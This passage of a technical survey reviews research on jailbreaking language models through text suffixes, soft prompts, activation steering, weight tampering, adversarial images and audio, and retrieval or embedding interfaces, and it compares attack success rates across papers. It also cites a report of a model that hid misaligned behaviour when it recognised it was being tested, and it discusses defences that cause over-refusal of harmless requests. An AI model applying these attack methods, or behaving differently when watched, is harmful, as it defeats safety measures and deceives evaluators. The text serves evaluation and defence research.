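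MixAT was still vulnerable to GCG. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training data lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the total success rate to 15%, but training took about eight times as long. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after embedding-space training and on 7.5% after MixAT.

These percentages are rough because each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 points. MixAT's advantage over its variant is only five requests. The paper's abstract puts MixAT's total below 20%, which isn't true for Llama-3-8B.

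Some of the protection also probably comes from refusing too much, since a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that resembles an attack. The experiments included 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense. The original Llama model answered 98% of them, compared with 63.6% for the released LAT model, 48.4% after embedding-space training and 40% after MixAT.

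### Proving that no small edit works

A certified bound replaces the search with a proof that covers every edit in the ball. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, derives one for a simple classifier that flags toxic text. The classifier is a linear state space model, which reads embeddings $u_1, u_2, \dots$ one at a time and keeps a running state $x_t$:

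$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad s_t = C x_t + D u_t$$

The classifier flags the text if the final score $s_t$ is positive. The attacker may shift every number in every embedding by up to $\delta$. The classifier's reachable set is the set of scores the attacker can produce with these shifts. If this set is all on the correct side of zero, no permitted shift can change whether the text is flagged.

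To bound the set, Thapliyal tracks how far each number in the state can move in either direction. Let $r_t$ be the largest of these distances. Each step multiplies the old uncertainty by at most $\|A\|$ and adds the effect of the new shift:

$$r_t \le \|A\|\, r_{t-1} + \delta \|B\|$$

The norm $\|A\|$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. If $\|A\| < 1$, the uncertainty is at most $\delta\|B\|/(1-\|A\|)$, however long the text is.

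For example, suppose all the quantities are single numbers, with $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and the score equals the state. The uncertainty is 0.1 after one token, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and never exceeds 0.2. If the unperturbed score is 0.5, every reachable score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the classifier always flags the text. With $A = 0.9$, the limit would be 1, so the attacker could push the score below zero in a long enough text.

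Thapliyal added a penalty during training for values of $\|A\|$ above 1, which increased the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%. He also claims that the uncertainty must grow without limit when the norm is 1 or more. That isn't true in general. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has norm 2, but applying it twice gives zero, so the effect of any shift disappears after two steps. The calculated range can also be wider than the true one, because the method treats the numbers in the state as if they could move independently. An example without a certificate may therefore still be safe from every permitted shift.

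Even a perfect certificate covers only perturbations that change each embedding coordinate by at most $\delta$. It doesn't apply to a suffix, which adds new positions, or to a synonym whose embedding differs by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate. Thapliyal notes that relating $\delta$ to actual changes in wording requires separate calibration.

The proof also covers only this linear classifier. Thapliyal built a more complex detector for jailbreak prompts, but its high detection rates were measured in experiments rather than proved, and a standard logistic regression did at least as well. Neither result gives a bound for a model that generates text. A certificate for a filter guarantees that small shifts won't change how the filter classifies a prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model behind the filter will refuse.

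### When every edit succeeds

Most internal attacks on open models succeed, so evaluators have to interpret a success more often than a failure. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) placed a few free vectors after a harmful instruction and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model began an affirmative reply. They did not limit the vectors' size because they wanted to find the worst behaviour each model was capable of.

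They collected an answer at each stage of the search and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful. By this measure, the success rate was 100% on every model tested except Vicuna, where it was 99.4% with a single vector. A single set of vectors also worked for many requests. When they optimised the vectors on half of the requests and tested them on the other half, the success rate was close to 100% for all models.

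For comparison, they cite success rates for the GCG token attack of 99.0% on Vicuna and 56.0% on Llama 2. The attack with free vectors broke both models almost every time, so an evaluator can't use its success rate to tell which model is more vulnerable to text.

Some of the difference between models reappears under a stricter count. When Schwinn and colleagues scored only the first answer in which the model gave the affirmative opening, the success rate fell to 68.5% on Llama 2 but only slightly on the other models. How easily an edit succeeds may be more informative than whether one succeeds at all.

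They also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, free vectors recovered much more than direct questions did. To their surprise, repeated sampling was a strong attack on unlearned models too. It used no vectors and drew up to 100 answers per question at a well-chosen level of randomness. In this case, the vectors revealed knowledge that text could also bring out. The result somewhat overstates how well sampling works, since a model that gives 100 different answers may hit on the right one by chance.

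### Forecasting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators want to know how well a model will withstand text attacks that don't exist yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering with a model helps to predict this. Tampering here means changing either activations or weights, so it includes more than activation edits.

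"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" used eight methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tested 65 models: eight checkpoints from each method and one model from earlier work. It tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks, and measured success by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it couldn't simply dictate each answer, as Fort's vectors could.

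Fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimates of how well text attacks would work. Che and colleagues fine-tuned each model both by updating all the weights and by using LoRA, and took the better result. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own attacks, which most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the models.

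This pattern is empirical. The inclusion argument for activation edits assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning recovers everything a prompt can. The remaining models show that fine-tuning sometimes recovers less.

The estimates are also far from precise. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint for several methods, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
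|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |

Text attacks recovered very little of the original model's knowledge from the model with representation rerouting, while tampering recovered most of it. Tampering recovered only slightly more from ELM, but text attacks recovered much more. An evaluator who saw only the tampering results in the last column would think the two models were almost equally weak. Adding LAT to RMU didn't make it more robust to either type of attack.

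Attacks on embeddings and activations didn't provide the same cautious upper estimate, but their success correlated with that of text attacks. The success of pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and of fine-tuning on harmless text also correlated with it. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues also used the results of some attacks to predict the worst result of the text attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 if all four used text, and at 0.83 if some could be tampering attacks.

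The correlations were weaker for the Institute's attacks, where only pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained clearly predictive. The 65 models are also closely related, since they all come from one original model and most are successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs. For this reason, Che and colleagues warn against treating their p-values as formal tests.

Training a model to refuse differs from removing its knowledge, so they repeated the comparison on nine Llama models with different kinds of refusal training, including one that its developer had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than text attacks. They found no reliable correlation between the success rates of tampering and of their main text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a commercial attack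 that works over several turns of conversation.

### A defence that stops one attack but not the other

Mishra and colleagues compared a steering attack with a much simpler one on 572 harmful requests. The simpler attack started the reply with a word that sounded like the beginning of an answer and let the model continue from there. The table gives each attack's success rate.

| Model | No attack | First word fixed | Steering |
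|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B after LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

On most of the models without LAT, the simple attack worked almost as well as steering. On Llama-3-8B, LAT stopped the simple attack completely, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that a defence can block text attacks without blocking steering.

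They call fixing the first word of the reply a black-box attack because it requires no access to weights or activations. In a chat, however, the model writes the reply, so the user can ask for a certain first word but can't set it. The table therefore compares steering with a token attack that requires more access than an ordinary user has.

The scoring makes the high figures less certain. Mishra and colleagues judged answers by searching for particular strings. Schwinn and colleagues, who also used lists of refusal phrases, note that this method can count nonsense as harmful if it contains none of the phrases, and can miss a harmful answer that contains one. A fixed first word also rules out the most common openings of a refusal. In one published example, the model starts an answer and immediately adds a strong warning.

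The LAT model may still be vulnerable to text attacks despite its zeros. The released LAT version of Llama-3-8B in the *MixAT* experiments, which may be the same model, refused nearly all plain requests, but at least one text attack succeeded on 40% of the requests. PAIR alone succeeded on 20%. An evaluator who saw that fixing the first word never worked and dismissed the steering result as irrelevant to ordinary users would have been wrong about many requests.

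### A safety margin or a false alarm?

Che and colleagues argue for using tampering attacks, which act on a model's internals, to provide a safety margin. Engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load, and evaluators could likewise test a model under attacks stronger than those it will face. Text attacks alone reveal only the worst behaviour that someone has managed to find. There are too many possible prompts to search, and attackers will keep inventing methods after a model's release. Tampering attacks also needed less computation than the best text attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments.

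A margin is most useful if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude model that gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was in a test, unsafe behaviour increased, and in one trial the rate of misaligned behaviour was 8%. Text tests had missed this behaviour, much as Hubinger's adversary would miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

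Mishra and colleagues object to studies that treat the ease of steering a model as evidence that its safety training will fail against prompts. Steering almost surely puts the model in states that no prompt produces, and users who can reach a model only through a chat window can't edit its activations. A developer who judged safety by resistance to steering would have to reject nearly every current model, including those that text attacks hardly affect, such as the one with representation rerouting. Training a model to resist steering might make it refuse many harmless requests without making it any safer for its actual users.

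But a particular result is a false alarm only if no prompt works, and a failed search for prompts doesn't establish that. Five text attacks recovered little from the model with representation rerouting, though a sixth might recover more, since the tampering result shows that there is still something to recover. That result gives a developer reason to try more text attacks on that model before relying on its refusals.

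Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the success rates of text attacks and internal edits separately. For the LAT version of Llama-3-8B, these would be about 40% for text and 91% for steering, although the two figures come from different requests and scoring methods. A company that publishes the weights has to plan for the steering figure. For a company that offers only a chat window, the text figure is closer to the actual risk, but it can rise whenever someone finds a better text attack.

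## Which attackers can supply more than text?

Anyone who can send a model an image or a recording can make it process vectors that correspond to no token. This gives the user less control than a full soft prompt would, because the user chooses only the pixels or sound and an encoder turns them into vectors. Fort names multimodal input and retrieval (where a system looks up documents for the model) as two prominent ways for an attacker to control activations directly. A company could also accept vectors from its customers, and anyone who has a model's weights can bypass all these interfaces.

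| Channel | What the attacker sets | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Image or audio, continuous encoder | pixels or sound | the encoder produces only some vectors |
| Image, tokenised | pixels | every image becomes tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Retrieved document | the document's text | the model gets tokens, or vectors computed from them |
| Embedding interface | the input vectors | numerical precision and any checks |
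| Open weights | everything | hardware |

### How many vectors one image can reach

In many vision-language models, an image encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called an adapter maps them into the language model's embedding space, alongside the token embeddings. The vectors change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients back to the image.

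An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If each has 256 levels, there are

$$256^{150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224}$$

possible images. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-20b's, a text prompt would need about 68,000 tokens to offer as many choices.

A soft prompt of the same length has far more possible settings than an image. Suppose the encoder turns the image into 256 vectors of 2,880 numbers each, with 16 bits per number. Those vectors have $2^{11{,}796{,}480}$ possible settings, and images can produce at most one in $2^{10{,}592{,}256}$ of them. An image supplies at most 4,704 bits per vector, which is about a tenth of what a freely chosen vector holds but 267 times as much as a token.

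An attacker who wants the changes to be hard to see still keeps most of the image's capacity. If every value may move by up to 16 levels in either direction, it has 33 options instead of 256, and the image can still carry about 759,000 bits.

We can't tell from the count whether the reachable vectors include the ones an attacker needs, and many images may produce nearly the same vectors. The outputs of some encoders are very easy to control, though. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) made unnoticeable changes to images so that their embeddings in a joint image-text encoder matched those of chosen texts, and reports success every time. An earlier attack, *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), jailbroke several vision-language models with harmless-looking images optimised using only the vision encoder.

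Other models convert images into tokens. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, encodes an image as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with a token from a fixed set. Even if that set had 16,384 tokens, an image could supply at most 14,336 bits, about 1% of what its pixels contain. In such a model, an image is a token prompt made of tokens that a user can't type.

### Image, text and activation attacks on one model

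Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon-7B with images, text and an activation edit. Converting images to tokens blocks gradients, so they trained a small network to bypass that step and optimised the images through the network. For the text attack they used GCG with 20 extra tokens. Their activation edit removed a direction associated with refusal. The table gives success rates in per cent on 80 harmful requests. The last column shows the best result from optimising a single attack on up to 20 other requests.

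| Attack | Optimised for each request | Optimised on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8 | 50.0 |
| Image, with the shortcut in place | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Image, through the real tokenizer | 47.5 | not tested |
| Activation edit | not tested | 81.3 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text, but this holds only for images that bypass the real tokenizer through the shortcut. An ordinary user's images have to go through the real tokenizer, and those attacks succeeded less often than text. Images that used a second type of shortcut, which led straight to the embedding space, succeeded 70.0% of the time with the shortcut in place and 0% without it, because they relied on vectors that the real tokenizer never passes on.

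In the last column, text is lowest, continuous inputs are higher and activation edits are highest, as expected from the inclusions. The image result in that column comes from the second type of shortcut, so it presumably measures something closer to a soft prompt than to an image. The difference between the image and text results may also reflect the search, since the image attack needed only about a third as much computation as the text attack.

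In 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that perturbed images easily broke multimodal models, and conjectured that better text attacks might gain the same control. GCG, a text attack, has since come close to matching image attacks on the multimodal model Chameleon.

Rando and colleagues also tried Circuit Breakers, a defence trained only on text attacks. It cut the success rate to 3.8% or less for images optimised for individual requests and to 10.0% for GCG. Some of this protection is of little use because the defended model often produced gibberish.

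### Pictures and speech in commercial systems

Image input is now common. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, sent images with text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni through the developers' official interfaces between October 2025 and January 2026. They used 363 harmful scenarios in English and Spanish, each with a text version and an image version. Human raters judged the answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success.

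The attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time with images and 26.0% without. For Pixtral Large in English, the text versions succeeded more often, at 55.4% against 45.5%. But people had made or chosen these images by hand, so the experiment tests pictures as a way to convey meaning, not the huge number of pixel patterns that only an optimiser would find.

A larger comparison, *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. It combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or as an image of the text). Across 16 models, delivering the instruction as an image didn't consistently help the attacker. The wording mattered most, and pictures of credentials or authorisation documents made models noticeably more compliant.

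*Beyond Text* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Models that never complied with plain text requests complied with up to 74% of them when the same content was presented as images or audio. Most of these attacks also disguise the request, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the disguise. Spoken requests with no disguise succeeded 19% to 25% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that text filters blocked. This suggests that for some models, safety training or filtering covers speech less well than text.

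#### What sound adds

A recording contains tone, pace and background noise as well as words. At 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, one second of sound takes 256,000 bits, about as many as 14,500 tokens. The encoder may discard most of that information.

*JALMBench* (2025) tested 12 audio-language models with the same attacks as text and as speech. Speech usually succeeded more often, although two models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, were more vulnerable to text. Attacks designed for audio succeeded more often still, and the strongest, AdvWave, almost always worked. In *SPIRIT* (2025), adding optimised noise to spoken requests jailbroke Qwen2-Audio 79.47% of the time, but random noise didn't have this effect. Text requests to Qwen2-Audio's language model never succeeded, but they were apparently not optimised, so the result doesn't show that speech can do something text can't.

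The gap between audio and text attacks is smaller when the text attacks are stronger. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) converted existing text jailbreaks into speech and found that they matched and often beat attacks designed for audio, even when the attacker could use only audio. Control over sound can still help. On GPT-4o Realtime, a commercial model that accepts speech input, *Now You Hear Me* (2026) raised AdvWave's success rate on one benchmark from 87.00% to 96.33% by changing the phrasing and delivery style.

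### Can an attacker optimise an image without the weights?

Optimising an image usually requires gradients, which users of a closed model don't have. They can instead optimise the image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open vision-language models. The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had safety training. They had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no models outside the group.

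The image attack transferred only between very similar models. The models compared started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data. An image that scored about 87.5% for harmfulness on the first model scored 40% to 60% on the others, compared with about 15% before the attack. Further training weakened the effect. After two more passes through the data, a later version of the attacked model scored about 40%, compared with its normal 30%.

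In Rando and colleagues' experiments, adversarial text transferred between models better than adversarial images did. GCG text optimised on Chameleon raised the attack success rate on a LLaVA model from 8.8% to as much as 41.3%, while images raised it to 10.0%.

#### Same function, different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. One network computes an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and reads it with $Q^\top w$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input works equally well on both. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal state changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

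For example, let $w = (1,0)$ and let $Q$ swap the two coordinates. The vector $\delta = (1,0)$ changes the first network's output by 1 and the second's by 0. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 2,880 dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second's output by only about 1.5% as much on average, and half the time in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors and moved them between independently trained models with vectors of the same length. The prompts mostly had no effect on the new models.

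The proof applies less directly to images, because models share pixels as an input. If two models computed the same function of the pixels, the proof would imply that attacks transfer perfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like an internal perturbation because each model's adapter maps it into different coordinates. In support, they optimised the adapter's output vectors directly, against the language model alone, and these attacks did transfer. However, an attacker who can only upload an image can't set those vectors directly.

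#### Newer attacks that transfer

Later attacks have had more success. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) report that a single image achieved a success rate of up to 93% on certain models, higher than universal text prompts did. They also claim that an image optimised on several models together transfers to unseen architectures.

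In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised one image on a single open model. They rotated, scaled and shifted the image as they optimised it, and rewarded any reply with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact reply. On five other open models and one set of requests, the average success rate rose from 5.96% to 52.19%. On GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, it rose from 20.00% to 32.26%.

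The attack also rewords the request, which accounts for some of that increase. In a test on four of the open models, rewording alone averaged about 26%, compared with about 58% with the image added. The three commercial models are also small and no longer recent, so the result is weak evidence about a developer's strongest models.

Making a model misidentify a picture is much easier. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered each colour value by at most 16 of 255 levels to make one picture resemble another in the late layers of three public CLIP encoders. They then gave the altered pictures to ten commercial models that they hadn't used to compute the changes. On average, the models described the other picture 77.1% of the time. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's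 success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

The different goals probably explain why these images transfer and most jailbreak images don't. Separately trained encoders have to represent what a picture shows in roughly similar ways, but there is no such constraint on how a meaningless pattern affects a language model's refusals.

Making a model misperceive an image adds little to what an attacker can make it write, since anyone who wants a description of a market can upload a photo of one. The misperception is dangerous when a person and a model look at the same picture. When Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images, the rate at which models detected them fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

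### Who writes a retrieved vector?

Most outsiders who attack through retrieval can supply only text. In the usual pipeline, as *REIS* (2025) describes it, the system compares vectors only to find relevant passages, then gives those passages to the model as text. Someone who plants a document in the database therefore controls only tokens.

Some retrieval systems give the model vectors as well as text. *Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) compresses each document into an embedding and adds it to the model's vocabulary as a single token. *R^2AG* (2024) places a vector with information from the retrieval step in front of each document's token embeddings.

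Even there, a planted document gives its author only indirect control, because an encoder computes the vector from the text. A document of $n$ tokens has at most $V^n$ versions, so with everything else fixed it can produce at most $V^n$ different vectors, however many numbers each contains. Someone who can write to the stored vectors has much more freedom. Fort therefore attributes direct access to whoever controls the retrieval pipeline, normally the operator or an intruder.

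### Embedding interfaces and open weights

An interface that accepts embeddings would let its users supply any soft prompt. The provider could reject vectors that are unusually long or far from any token, but the vectors still allowed would far outnumber the tokens in the vocabulary. Accepting only exact token embeddings would limit users to what they could already do with tokens, which would make the interface pointless.

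A customer without the weights would still have to find a useful soft prompt. The failed transfers between independent models suggest this is hard, unless the provider built its model from an open one. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saved 13 versions. Soft prompts optimised on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open model and sells access through an embedding interface may therefore be exposed to attacks that anyone can prepare on the original.

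Attackers who have a model's weights can supply more than text, even if the model was released for text only. Anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, can replace its embeddings, edit its activations or retrain it. If a model has an image encoder, they can skip it and supply their own vectors in place of its output. Limits on pixels and tokens matter to these attackers only if they want an attack that also works on a copy someone else runs.
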